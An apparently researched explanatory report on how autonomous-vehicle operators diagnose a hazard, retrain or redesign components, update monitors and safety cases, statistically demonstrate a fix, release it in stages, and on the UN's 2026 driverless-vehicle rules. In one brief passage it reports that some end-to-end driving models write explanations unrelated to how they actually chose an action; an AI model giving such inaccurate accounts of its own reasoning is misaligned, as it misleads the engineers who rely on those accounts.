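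Engineers can narrow down the cause by replacing one component's output with the correct values and running the scene again. Esen and Liao's simulator provides the true position and type of every obstacle, so engineers can give the braking software this information instead of the detector's output. If the car then stops, the detector was at fault. If it still drives on, something after the detector is wrong as well.

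Judging by the written requirements, this second problem is possible. One requires the car to brake fully if it detects a *pedestrian* within a set distance and time to collision. A car could meet that requirement and still drive into a dog it had correctly identified. Retraining the detector would then be only part of the fix.

Two standard methods help with this search. *Fault tree analysis* starts from the violated requirement and works back through possible causes. For example, the car may not have braked because the detector missed the animal, and the detector may have missed it because the training data contained no animals. *Failure mode and effects analysis* starts from a component's failure and follows its consequences, which shows what else could go wrong when the detector misses something.

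Both methods need software with separate parts. Some newer cars use *end-to-end* software, in which one large model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. Engineers can update such a model quickly with new data, but Nouri notes that they cannot trace an error from part to part in the same way and have more difficulty finding the cause of a failed test. Some of these models also produce a written explanation of each action. That explanation may be unrelated to how the model chose the action, so it is weak evidence about the cause of an error.

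### Searching for variants

A fix should cover the whole class of events that the recorded one belongs to. Ten kinds of animal, five distances, four lighting conditions and three degrees of concealment behind parked cars already make 600 scenes. Esen and Liao used the search program OpenSBT to find dangerous scenarios without trying every combination. It scores each simulated run, for example by how close the car came to another actor, and creates new scenes by varying the most dangerous ones. Engineers could use this method to look for animals that a retrained detector still misses.

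Engineers can also make variants from recordings of real roads. *3D Gaussian splatting* rebuilds a recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which they can edit or view from a new position. Nouri tested how far the viewpoint can move before the images become misleading. He used the CARLA simulator because it can also produce the true view from the new position. After a shift of 10 metres along the road, the share of detections that were correct and the share of objects found both stayed above 80%. After a shift of 3 metres to the side, some measures fell below 60%.

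A one-way lane for the parking car is at least three metres wide. If engineers rebuilt the animal scene as seen from one lane over, the detector might fail because of the distorted image rather than the animal. They would first have to check how well it finds familiar objects from that position.

Retraining on the recorded event alone is risky because a narrow test can make the result look better than it is. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on 80 digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. The classifier then identified every test digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees, when guessing would have identified about 10%. Engineers who tested only small rotations would have missed this failure.

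In the same way, a detector retrained on images of one brown dog, seen from the side in daylight, may recognise the next brown dog but miss a black cat at night. More varied images would help with animals, but the detector may also miss other hazards, such as a shopping trolley or a person lying on the ground. No collection of images will include everything that can turn up in a car park.

### Revising the analysis and choosing a change

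The wording of the new entry in the hazard analysis affects how much the fix will cover. If engineers write "collision with an animal", they will have to add another entry after an event involving a shopping trolley. "The car drives towards an object that its detector has not registered" covers both. They then have to change the safety goal and the braking requirement to match. Other tools in Esen and Liao's project search the requirements for gaps and contradictions, or use records of simulated runs to suggest changes to the requirements and the operational design domain.

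Only then can engineers sensibly compare ways to meet the new requirement:

| Change | Example for the parking car | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a component | Train the detector on many kinds of animals | Nobody listed the hazard | It may miss variants or get worse at something else |
| Add a rule | Brake for any solid object in the lane | Nobody listed the hazard, or the response was wrong | More needless stops |
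| Add a sensor | Cover the area below the camera's view | A sensor misses things more often than assumed, or the car can't see enough to respond well | Every car needs new hardware |
| Narrow the operational design domain permanently | Exclude garages beside parks | The hazard is more frequent than assumed in certain places | Customers there lose the service |
| Change the fallback | After a stop, stay still until the space around the car is clear | The response was wrong | The car may block a lane for longer |
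| Add a monitor | Count how often the detector disagrees with the depth and motion estimates | The frequency was misjudged or is still uncertain | The hazard itself remains |

For the missed animal, a rule that brakes for any solid object has an advantage over retraining because it doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated the object. The rule would need input from something other than the detector, such as the depth estimates or a lidar. It might also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag, which is a nuisance at 10 km/h but could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Retraining lets the car react more intelligently, for instance by giving a nervous dog more room. The two changes work well together because the rule protects against whatever the detector still misses.

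Nouri points out that a new sensor also needs its own power supply and computer to fail independently of the old one. Adding a sensor is therefore one of the slower remedies for a fleet already on the road.

Narrowing the operational design domain may be the only choice if no design can meet the requirement at an acceptable cost. In the development process that Loba and colleagues build on, engineers who find a requirement infeasible go back and change what the system is supposed to do. But a narrower domain removes the hazard only if it excludes the conditions that cause it. For example, excluding garages beside parks would not remove the hazard posed by dogs, because dogs also visit other garages.

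### Updating the monitor

When engineers change a detector, they may also need to change the monitor that checks it, and the wrong update can remove protection. Suppose the parking car also had a novelty detector that flags images unlike its training data. If engineers retrain only the object detector, the novelty detector will keep raising alarms about animals that the car now handles well. If they add the animal images to the training data for both detectors, those alarms will stop, even for animals that the object detector still misses.

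Suppose a hypothetical fleet encounters 1,000 animals a year, and retraining cuts the share that its detector misses from 90% to 10%. The detector would still miss 100 animals a year. A monitor that caught 80% of those would leave 20 undetected, while a monitor that had learned to treat animals as normal might miss nearly all 100. Engineers should therefore measure how often the retrained detector misses animals before they make the monitor less sensitive.

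FuzzOD is less exposed to this problem because it detects disagreement between the detector's output and the depth and motion estimates, rather than novelty. If the retrained detector finds the dog, the alarm stops without any change to the monitor, but the disagreement remains if the detector misses the cat. FuzzOD's thresholds still need checking, because a new detector may place its boxes slightly differently and so disagree with the estimates more or less often.

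### Tracing the event through the safety case

The animal violated the assumption that everything the car can meet belongs to a class in the detector's training data. Three claims depend on that assumption: that the detector finds whatever is in the lane, that the brakes act in time, and that the car hits nothing. The claim that the car measures its own position accurately doesn't depend on it, so it can stay. Four claims are easy to sort this way, but a real safety case may contain hundreds.

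Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose software support for this work. They draw the safety case in *Goal Structuring Notation*, a kind of diagram that connects each claim to the narrower claims and the evidence beneath it. Labels on a claim identify the monitor that watches it, the condition that the monitor checks, and the estimated cost of producing the evidence again. The process after an alarm is as follows:

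1. A monitor finds that an assumption has failed, or confidence in a claim falls below a limit such as 0.95. The software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log.
2. Engineers gather the reopened claims, the logs, any incident reports and the changes to the design.
3. They follow the links and classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
4. For each invalid or uncertain claim, they choose between a new proof, a simulation and a manual review. They set priorities by cost and importance for safety.
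5. They attach the new evidence, raise the claim's version number, and restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

The example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It patrols at full speed when radiation is low, slows down above one threshold, and stops and waits for retrieval above a higher one. It must avoid forbidden zones, such as known radiation hot spots. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the robot's control logic with one tool and used another, PRISM, to calculate probabilities such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone.

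Suppose the safety case assumes a 1% chance of straying into a forbidden zone on each move, but records from operation show 3%. Over four moves, the chance of straying at least once rises from 3.9% to 11.5%. Engineers could then classify the claims like this:

| Claim | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The robot seldom enters a forbidden zone | Invalid | Recalculate, then reduce the risk |
| The robot usually completes its route | Uncertain | Recalculate |
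| The expected number of radiation exposures is acceptable | Uncertain | Review by hand |
| The robot slows down when radiation is moderately high | Valid | None |

A person needs to review the exposure claim because the mathematical model ends a mission as soon as the robot strays. If the robot became more likely to stray, missions in the model would end sooner and the calculated number of exposures would probably fall, even though the robot would be entering hot spots more often. Software that simply repeated the calculation could therefore produce a reassuring number when the claim had become less safe.

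Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of this scheme that engineers use before release. Their software repeats the PRISM calculations whenever an engineer saves a changed specification, then regenerates the matching part of the safety case. Engineers still insert the labels and link the other tool's results by hand. The monitors, the sorting of claims and the selective renewal of evidence are future work, so nobody has yet shown that the five steps save time after a real event.

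The scheme also needs a record of which documents support which claims. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, cite research in which practitioners assessed the impact of changes mostly by hand, sometimes without any such record. Their tool, which they tried on an autonomous underwater vehicle, links parts of the safety case to items in engineering documents and models, so that software can list the claims that may be affected when an item changes. For the parking car, linking the detector's claims to the list of expected actors would show which claims to reopen when somebody adds animals to the list.

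This tracing can identify too many effects of a change or too few. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite findings that engineers tend to overestimate the impact of a change, so they repeat work whose results still hold. A missing link is more dangerous, because a claim then remains in place even though its evidence no longer supports it.

Loba and colleagues warn against waiting until the design is finished to write the safety case, because a team that gathers evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever evidence it has. For example, after a fix, a team with excellent test results for dogs might claim only that the car detects dogs.

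### What slows the cycle in industry

Many software companies release changes continuously, watch how they perform and correct them within days, a practice called *DevOps* (development and operations). A car maker can't simply copy this, because it must finish the required safety work before each release. Nouri uses the name *DevSafeOps* for a process that combines DevOps with this safety work.

Each round begins with a *change impact analysis*, in which engineers work out which components and documents a change affects. ISO 26262 requires this even for small changes. The team then updates the hazard analysis and the requirements at levels from the whole vehicle down to single pieces of software. Finally, it builds and tests the new version and argues that it is safe.

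To find out what makes this slow, Nouri and his co-authors interviewed eight industry experts and reviewed 62 studies. The review identified 11 challenges and 26 proposed solutions. The slow steps included updating the requirements and the safety analysis, repeating the tests, and renewing the safety case and certification. Most public safety reports by developers of autonomous cars described simulation or road tests, but only one covered requirements and only one covered safety analysis. These gaps make the other companies' methods hard for outsiders to judge, though they don't prove that the companies neglect these steps.

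Suppliers add another delay. A car maker may buy the detector from one company and the brakes from another, and neither wants to reveal how its product works. STPA, the method of analysing control loops described earlier, works best when the analyst can see the whole system. Nouri adapted it so that each supplier receives its safety requirements from the car maker and treats the rest of the car as a single block. Of 14 experts interviewed, 11 recommended this version. This suggests it is practical, but the interviews did not measure how much time it saves.

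### Language models in the safety work

Nouri also tested whether large language models could speed up the hazard analysis. A single request for a complete analysis gave unsatisfactory results, so he and his colleagues divided the work into small tasks, such as describing a scenario or assessing its risk, and gave each to a separate model call with its own instructions. Nine experts from three companies reviewed the output of the first version. After improvements, four experts at a car maker tried the tool on a new vehicle function, which the model could not have seen in public examples.

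On average, most of the output met the ten quality criteria, and the experts found the tool useful. But the model misinterpreted some specialist terms, had trouble with diagrams, and wrote some irrelevant or badly worded requirements. The experts insisted that a human review everything it produces. Nouri also warns that testing a model on a familiar function such as emergency braking can overstate its ability, because its training data may include published hazard analyses.

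Human review catches wrong entries more reliably than missing ones. An engineer can delete an irrelevant requirement, but if the model's output omits animals, nothing in it prompts the engineer to think of them. A model that repeats common examples may therefore help least with new hazards, where the team most needs new ideas.

A simulator can test code before engineers review it. Nouri and his colleagues asked six models to write four driving functions, then used a simulator to pass on to engineers only the code that worked and passed basic tests. All six models wrote working code for simple braking based on the car's speed. Only GPT-4 produced a fully successful version of the hardest function, steering around an obstacle to avoid a collision. In another experiment, models that received the simulator's test reports and corrected their code passed 9.2% more test cases.

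The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Even if they do, faster coding may not shorten the cycle much, because the interviews and the review did not identify coding as a bottleneck. If a redesign takes 30 days and coding takes three of them, eliminating the coding time would still leave 27 days. Nouri advises against letting current models write the safety argument, although they could produce a fluent one, because writing it is the last chance to notice missing evidence.

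### Learning during operation

A more radical way to save time is to let the machine retrain itself while it operates. Goodman and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, developed a prototype intended to track activity on aircraft carrier decks. They argue that a machine's working environment always differs from its training data, so a machine that never changes will gradually perform worse. Learning on board could correct this without waiting for a new release.

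The main objection to letting a machine retrain itself is that its design would no longer match the one that engineers checked and the safety case describes. If 1,000 cars learned separately, they would end up with 1,000 slightly different designs. Engineers would learn less about the other cars from testing one, and could no longer assume that a fault found in one was present in the rest. It is also hard to see how they could do the required change impact analysis for every car each time it learned something.

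Goodman and colleagues acknowledge two further risks. A network that learns something new may forget what it knew before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. It may also reinforce its own mistakes, because nobody labels the new data. A car that mistook a dog for a shadow could train on the image as another shadow and become more confident in its error.

Their prototype therefore keeps a reserve copy of each network's settings. It replaces that copy with the newly learned version only if the new version meets the safety and performance standards and the old one fails them. The operator can relax the second condition so that the old version only has to perform worse than the new one. A human has to approve each replacement unless the operator has switched that requirement off. The prototype checks for forgetting with a fixed set of test images. But it can't measure its accuracy on new,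 unlabelled images, so it relies on confidence scores, which were correlated with accuracy in the tests.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Goodman and colleagues started with digits rotated by up to 20 degrees and gradually increased the rotation. Retraining kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range when the data changed slowly, but made no significant difference when the data changed quickly. The boundary between slow and quick is unclear, because they describe the quick change as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20 degrees per step. Each result is also an average of only three runs on simple images, which are very different from conditions on a ship's deck or a road.

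On this evidence, learning on board suits gradual changes, such as a lens that slowly clouds, better than the sudden appearance of an animal. Even for gradual changes, a car doesn't have to act on what it learns immediately. It could run the new version in *shadow mode*, in which the software makes decisions that don't control the car, and send the results to engineers, who would check one version for the whole fleet. This loses much of the speed of learning on board, but the parking car needs that speed only if its fallback is unreliable. If the monitor stops the car for every animal, waiting a few weeks for a checked detector causes some needless delays in the car park. The operator can close the affected garages during that wait if the monitor misses some animals.

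## Showing that the fix works and returning to service

Before an operator lifts a restriction, its engineers have to show that the changed car is safer than the old one. For the parking car, they need to know whether the retrained detector handles the recorded event, whether it handles other animals, and whether the change has broken anything else. Each question needs its own evidence:

| Question | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
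|---|---|---|
| Does the new version handle the recorded event? | Replay of the recording, and a simulated copy of the scene | Every other animal |
| Does it handle the whole class of events? | Varied simulation and re-enactments on a test track | Variants nobody thought of, and differences between tests and real roads |
| Has the change broken anything else? | Regression tests and supervised driving | Faults too rare to appear during testing |

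### Testing the fix

Passing a rerun of the recorded scene is little evidence that the fix works unless the old version still fails in that scene. Software timing can vary between simulation runs, so the old version may fail only some of the time. If it fails in 30% of reruns, an unfixed car would pass a single rerun 70% of the time but ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

To test the whole class of events, engineers need many variants. In one of BMW's examples, a vehicle juts into the car's lane. This happens too rarely to test on the road, so Werling and colleagues describe re-enacting it 1,000 times on a test track. For each run, they draw the car's speed and the obstacle's position and angle at random from data collected by customers' cars. Random draws keep engineers from choosing mostly scenes they expect the car to pass.

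Werling and colleagues also recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data, because developers might otherwise tune the software to it, even unintentionally. For the same reason, once engineers have corrected the detector using a scene the detector failed on, they need new scenes to test it.

*Regression tests* repeat the tests that the old version passed. A change can cause new failures even when the total score improves. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenes and the new one passes 9,930. The change may have fixed 50 scenes and broken 20, including one in which the car no longer stops for a child on a scooter.

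The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs without this detail can make a safety claim dangerously optimistic, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. In their invented example, a safety monitor misses two dangers and intervenes needlessly twice in 50,000 decisions. A new version that missed four dangers and never intervened needlessly would have the same number of failures but be more dangerous.

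In supervised driving, a safety driver watches the new version in real traffic and takes over if necessary. It is often hard to tell afterwards whether the driver needed to intervene, because braking changes what happens next. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the model the analysts use.

### How far a car must drive without an event

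Suppose the old version caused one event per million miles, and the new version has driven T miles without one. By the Poisson formula given earlier, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT), where λ is now the rate per mile. This probability is 5% when λT is about 3, so engineers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below

λ = 3 / T

A tenfold reduction would mean at most one event per 10 million miles. To show this, the new version has to drive 30 million miles (3 × 10 million) without an event. A fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day would need 300 days.

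Even a good fix may fail this test. If a fix reduced the rate exactly tenfold, an average of three events would still occur in 30 million miles, so the fix would have only a 5% chance of passing. A fix that reduced the rate a hundredfold would pass about 74% of the time.

For rarer kinds of harm, the distances become impractical. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, cite a RAND study that applied this reasoning to deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The fleet of 1,000 cars would need seven and a half years to cover that distance.

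Like the earlier Poisson calculation, the rule assumes that events are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this assumption for automated cars. A thousand trips past the same parked lorry provide less evidence than a thousand trips past different lorries.

### Counting encounters instead of miles

The event rate depends on how often the car meets the hazardous situation and how likely it is to fail when it does. Retraining a detector changes only the probability of failure, so it makes sense to measure that directly, by counting encounters.

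Two hazards can have the same event rate but need very different amounts of testing:

| | Common situation, seldom mishandled | Rare situation, usually mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 900,000 miles |
| Old version fails in | 1% of encounters | 90% of encounters |
| Old event rate | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Failure probability after a tenfold reduction | 0.1% | 9% |
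| Failure-free encounters needed to show it | About 3,000 | About 32 |

In ordinary traffic, either test would take about 30 million miles, because the fleet has to wait for the encounters to happen. On a test track, engineers could re-enact them 30 times a day, which would take about 100 days for the common situation but little more than one day for the rare one. The parking car's problem with animals may be the rare kind, since its detector usually missed them.

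Counting miles can also make an untested fix look effective. If the operator has closed the garages where animals are common, the fleet may drive 30 million miles without hitting an animal because it met hardly any. Counting encounters would reveal this.

The result is also easier to apply elsewhere. Werling and colleagues estimate the injury risk from a partly blocked lane at 0.000056 per encounter and multiply it by 0.02 encounters per hour, which gives about 1.1 injuries per million hours. If such encounters were twice as frequent in another city but otherwise similar, engineers could double the result without repeating the tests.

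Staged encounters can show that a fix works only if they resemble real ones. Thirty-two runs with the same dummy dog in the same spot provide much less evidence than 32 varied encounters would.

### Estimates from few or no failures

The 3/T rule gives an upper limit, whereas risk calculations often need a single estimate. Dividing failures by trials gives zero if the car hasn't failed yet, which is too optimistic. Werling and colleagues instead use two Bayesian estimates:

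failure probability = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

failure rate = (failures + 1) / T

A Bayesian estimate combines test results with a *prior*, which describes what the engineers believed before the test. The prior for the failure probability treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the estimate starts at one half and moves towards the observed proportion of failures. The prior for the rate treats every value from zero upwards as equally likely. Statisticians call this prior *improper* because probabilities spread evenly over an infinite range cannot add up to 1.

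The first sensor in the earlier voting example had no misses in 1,000 encounters, so the first formula gives 1/1,002, or about 0.001. (Another worked example in BMW's framework prints this value as 0.0001, which is ten times too small.) For 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure, the estimated rate is 1/2,000 = 0.0005 per hour, and the 95% upper limit is three times as high, at 0.0015.

These priors are convenient, but they don't describe what engineers believe. Few would think a retrained detector is as likely to miss 99% of animals as 1%. The prior hardly matters with thousands of trials, but it can strongly affect the result when there are few trials and no failures.

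Zhao and colleagues address this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. Engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result. In one example, engineers are 90% confident before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst-case prior assigns the other 10% to the car being slightly less safe than human drivers.

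The odds that the car meets the human standard are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each fatality-free mile raises the odds slightly, and the required distance n follows from

9 × e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n) = 19

which gives about 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the 3/T rule. If the engineers were only 10% confident beforehand, they would need 476 million. The method saves testing only if good evidence supports the initial confidence.

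### How much of the old version's record counts

Software changes often, and restarting the mileage count after every update would make this kind of testing nearly endless. But counting all of the old version's safe miles toward the new one assumes that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much those miles should count when engineers are only partly confident in that assumption.

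In one example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, that whole record counts toward the new version, which needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

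The old version's record is evidence against both versions being dangerous, but not against the update having made a safe system dangerous. Only the new version's own miles can remove that doubt. The new version also starts without the 90% confidence that the old one started with, because its engineers initially believe only that it is probably no worse.

Under this method, once the old version's safe record passes a certain length, extending it further lowers confidence in the new version. The longer record gives more weight to the possibility that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse.

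Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with a stronger assumption, which they call *unconditional improvement*. However safe or unsafe the old version was, engineers have the same confidence φ that the new one is no worse. As the old version's failure-free record grows, the confidence they can claim in the new version approaches

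C = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of failure-free trips by the new version, p is the highest acceptable failure probability per trip, and ε is the lower probability the engineers aimed for. Before the new version's first trip, C equals φ. Therefore, however many trips the new version completes without failure, engineers can't become more confident in it than they are that the change did no harm.

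If φ is 90%, p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the new version needs about 830 failure-free trips to reach 95% confidence. Without the old record, and with 80% initial confidence that the new version meets its target, it would need about 1,730.

The assumption suits some fixes better than others. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the car, the new version should fail to stop only where the old one would have failed too. The rule that brakes for any solid object fits the assumption for collisions with things ahead, but not for rear-end collisions, because extra stops may cause new ones. The assumption is even harder to justify for retraining, because a retrained detector may miss things that the old one recognised.

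These calculations also assume that the old version never failed in the way the claim describes. After a hazard has appeared, the old version's record can support claims about other dangers, such as collisions with cyclists, but it cannot show that the new hazard is gone.

Similar methods apply when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

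### Releasing the new version in stages

Testing can still miss rare faults, so an operator can limit the harm by introducing the new version gradually:

| Stage | What it adds | When to stop | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Real traffic, without letting the new version control the car | It misses something that the old version handled | Switch off the shadow version |
| Supervised operation | The new version controls the car, with a safety driver | The driver has to prevent a collision | The driver takes over, and the car returns to the old version |
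| Small share of the fleet | Ordinary trips without a safety driver | The hazard recurs, or a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold | These cars leave service and return to the old version |
| Wider release | Enough driving to reveal rare faults | The hazard recurs more often than the criterion allows, or a new one appears | The fleet leaves the road in stages |

Shadow running is safe for other road users, but when the old version brakes and the new one would have driven on, engineers can only simulate what would have happened. In the opposite case, where the old version drives on safely and the new one would have braked, they can usually see that braking was unnecessary.

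Shadow-mode results can also update the separate estimates that Herd and colleagues make for each situation. If the car estimates a 70% probability of rain, a correct detection adds 0.7 to the count for rain and 0.3 to the count for dry weather. The 3/T rule also gives different limits when each situation is counted separately. Suppose the new version detects all of 100,000 pedestrians, but only 500 of them appeared in heavy rain. The 95% upper limit on its miss probability is then 0.003% overall but 0.6% in heavy rain.

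The small release limits how much harm a new fault can do before the operator reacts. Suppose the fault causes one event per 100,000 miles, and the operator needs three days to recognise the first event and withdraw the version. A fleet of 1,000 cars, driving 100 miles each per day, would have about three more events in that time. With only 50 cars on the new version, the expected number is 0.15. However, the first event would take an average of 20 days to occur in the smaller group, instead of one day.

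Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly engineers can expand a release. If engineers are 92% confident that the new version has no fault that could cause an accident, and it completes a trial without an accident, they can be about 95% confident that it will complete five times as much additional driving without one.

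Their method assumes the least favourable failure probability for the other 8% of cases. A very dangerous version would probably have failed in the trial, and a nearly perfect one would be unlikely to fail afterwards, so the worst case lies in between. It has about a 70% chance of surviving the trial, and a 0.7⁶ ≈ 12% chance of surviving the trial and the five further periods. The probability that a version which survived the trial also survives the rest is therefore

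(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.12) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.70) ≈ 0.95

How long this evidence lasts depends on the size of the fleet. If 50 cars operate for four weeks, they complete 200 car-weeks, which supports another 1,000. That is 20 weeks if the operator keeps running 50 cars, but only one week if it moves straight to its whole fleet of 1,000.

Under this method, a single accident removes all confidence, which Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable early in a release. They don't expect complex driving software to be free of faults, so for ordinary cars they offer the calculation only as an approximation for short early periods. The calculation also requires that neither the car nor its use changes, so an operator that updates the software again during the release must either show that the update did no harm or start a new trial.

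### When the old version is no longer a safe way back

The old version still contains the hazard that prompted the fix, so an operator who returns to it has to restore the interim restriction as well. For the parking car, the operator would close the affected garages again before switching back to the old detector.

The old version can also become unsafe for other reasons:

- The city has changed a road layout or the meaning of a sign.
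- The operator has opened new areas that the old version was never tested in.
- Later updates have corrected other hazards, which would return too.
- Engineers have changed the monitor, and the old detector has never run with it.
- The cars have a new sensor that the old software can't use.

Engineers can preserve the ability to roll back to the old version by testing it against each later change. This takes extra work, so at some point they will stop. They should record when that happens, because from then on the operator can respond to a bad release only by tightening restrictions or halting operation. They should also rehearse the rollback, since an untested one may fail when it is needed.

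### Releasing too early or too late

If a restricted fleet still encounters the hazard, delaying the fix to gather more evidence can lead to injuries. So can releasing it too early, because the change may contain a new fault. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems don't reliably reduce the probability of failure, which may rise in some versions and fall in others.

Suppose the hazard still causes one serious injury per 10 million miles under the restriction. The fix would reduce this tenfold, but with probability q it contains a new fault that causes one serious injury per million miles. The expected number of serious injuries per million miles is then

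- 0.1 with the old version under the restriction
- 0.01 + q with the new version

The new version is safer if q is below 9%. A small first release makes a somewhat higher q tolerable, because the operator may discover the fault before most of the fleet has it.

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to test for longer. If ten more days of testing would reduce q from 8% to 4%, and the fleet drives 100,000 miles a day, the old hazard would cause an expected 0.09 additional serious injuries during the wait. Halving q would prevent an expected 0.04 serious injuries for every million miles the fleet would drive before a faulty version was withdrawn. The wait is therefore worthwhile if it would take more than about 22 days to find and withdraw a faulty version.

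If the operator has halted the whole fleet, the hazard injures nobody, so there is little safety reason to hurry apart from the risk of the trips that passengers now make in other vehicles. But the operator is losing all its revenue, so this is when it is under the most commercial pressure to release the fix.

### What a return-to-service criterion should contain

As with the thresholds for imposing a restriction, an operator should write down its conditions for lifting one before it sees the test results. These conditions should cover deployment as well as design, because an improved detector doesn't help a car that never received the update. In their templates for safety arguments about machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly.

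For the parking car, a criterion might look like this:

| Part of the criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Reopen the garages beside parks to cars with the new detector, and only to those |
| Hazard | The car drives towards an object that its detector has not registered |
| Required performance | The car fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters with an animal, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence for the fix | The recorded scene, plus 300 failure-free encounters with varied animals, distances and lighting |
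| Evidence against side effects | Engineers have explained every regression test that the old version passed and the new one failed |
| Monitor | It still detects animals that the new detector misses |
| Release | Two weeks of shadow running, two weeks with a safety driver, then 20 cars for four weeks |
| Stopping rule | Withdraw the new version after any failure to stop for an animal |
| Way back | Close the garages again, then restore the old version |
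| Decision | Someone outside the team that built the fix approves each stage |

The figure of 300 encounters comes from the same rule as before, since 3 / 300 = 1%. The strict stopping rule suits the small release, but a large fleet would eventually trigger it even if the detector met its target. For wider release, the operator should instead set a limit on failures per encounter. It should also keep counting both, because a hazard can return after a fix, as happened after some of Waymo's fixes.

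The criterion should also require the team to respond to any failure during the 300 encounters by finding the cause, correcting it and restarting the count with new scenes. If engineers dismissed the failure as bad luck and kept testing until they had 300 successes in a row, an unsafe version would have many chances to pass. A car that fails in 2% of encounters has only about a 0.2% chance of getting through any given series of 300 without a failure, but it would eventually do so if the team kept trying.

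## Who must report, who can halt, who allows the return

A company can write sensible criteria for halting its fleet and returning it to service, then ignore them when the halt becomes expensive. The law can take some of these decisions away from the company. How far the law does this depends on what the company must report and how quickly, who can restrict operation, who checks the fix, and who permits the return.

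### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries admit vehicles to the market in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

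Neither version took effect with the June vote. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should start the process of putting some or all of the global regulation into national law, and must give written reasons if it decides that it can't.

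Under both versions, a manufacturer needs a safety case and a *safety management system*, the company's procedures for keeping its vehicles safe. UN News reports that auditors must check this system, which has to cover the vehicle's whole life. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the manufacturer must also investigate safety-relevant events in service, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to refine its list of hazards. For the parking car, that would make adding animals to the hazard analysis a legal duty.

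Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* divides the events manufacturers must report into "critical" and "significant" occurrences. Drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) tie the reporting thresholds partly to the event data recorder, a device that saves data when it detects a crash. Two industry associations object that this works poorly for lorries and buses because hard braking can also trigger their recorders. The accompanying guidance includes templates for short-term and periodic reports.

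A manufacturer may also have to report a performance problem that poses an unreasonable risk, even if it has not caused a crash. In the same set of papers, the engineering association SAE proposed judging this risk by how often the problem occurs and how severe it is. The test is reasonable, but the manufacturer is the first to apply it. If the parking car's detector missed every animal and its monitor stopped the car every time, the manufacturer could argue that the risk was acceptable and that the problem did not need to be reported.

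GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that during the negotiations an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other non-humans, proposed counting animals as "other road users". Other experts pointed out that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question until after the June vote.

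The rules require a fallback to a minimal risk condition. In autumn 2026, experts were still discussing what a manufacturer must record and report after such a fallback and when it should deactivate the system, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The UK also suggested requirements for what a car does when expected remote help does not come. Waymo's cars were in that position during the San Francisco power cut.

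An authority that has approved a vehicle type can withdraw its approval if the vehicles turn out not to comply. That stops new vehicles of the type from being sold as approved, but what happens to those already on the road depends on national law. So the UN rules don't give any single international body the power to halt a fleet or let it return.

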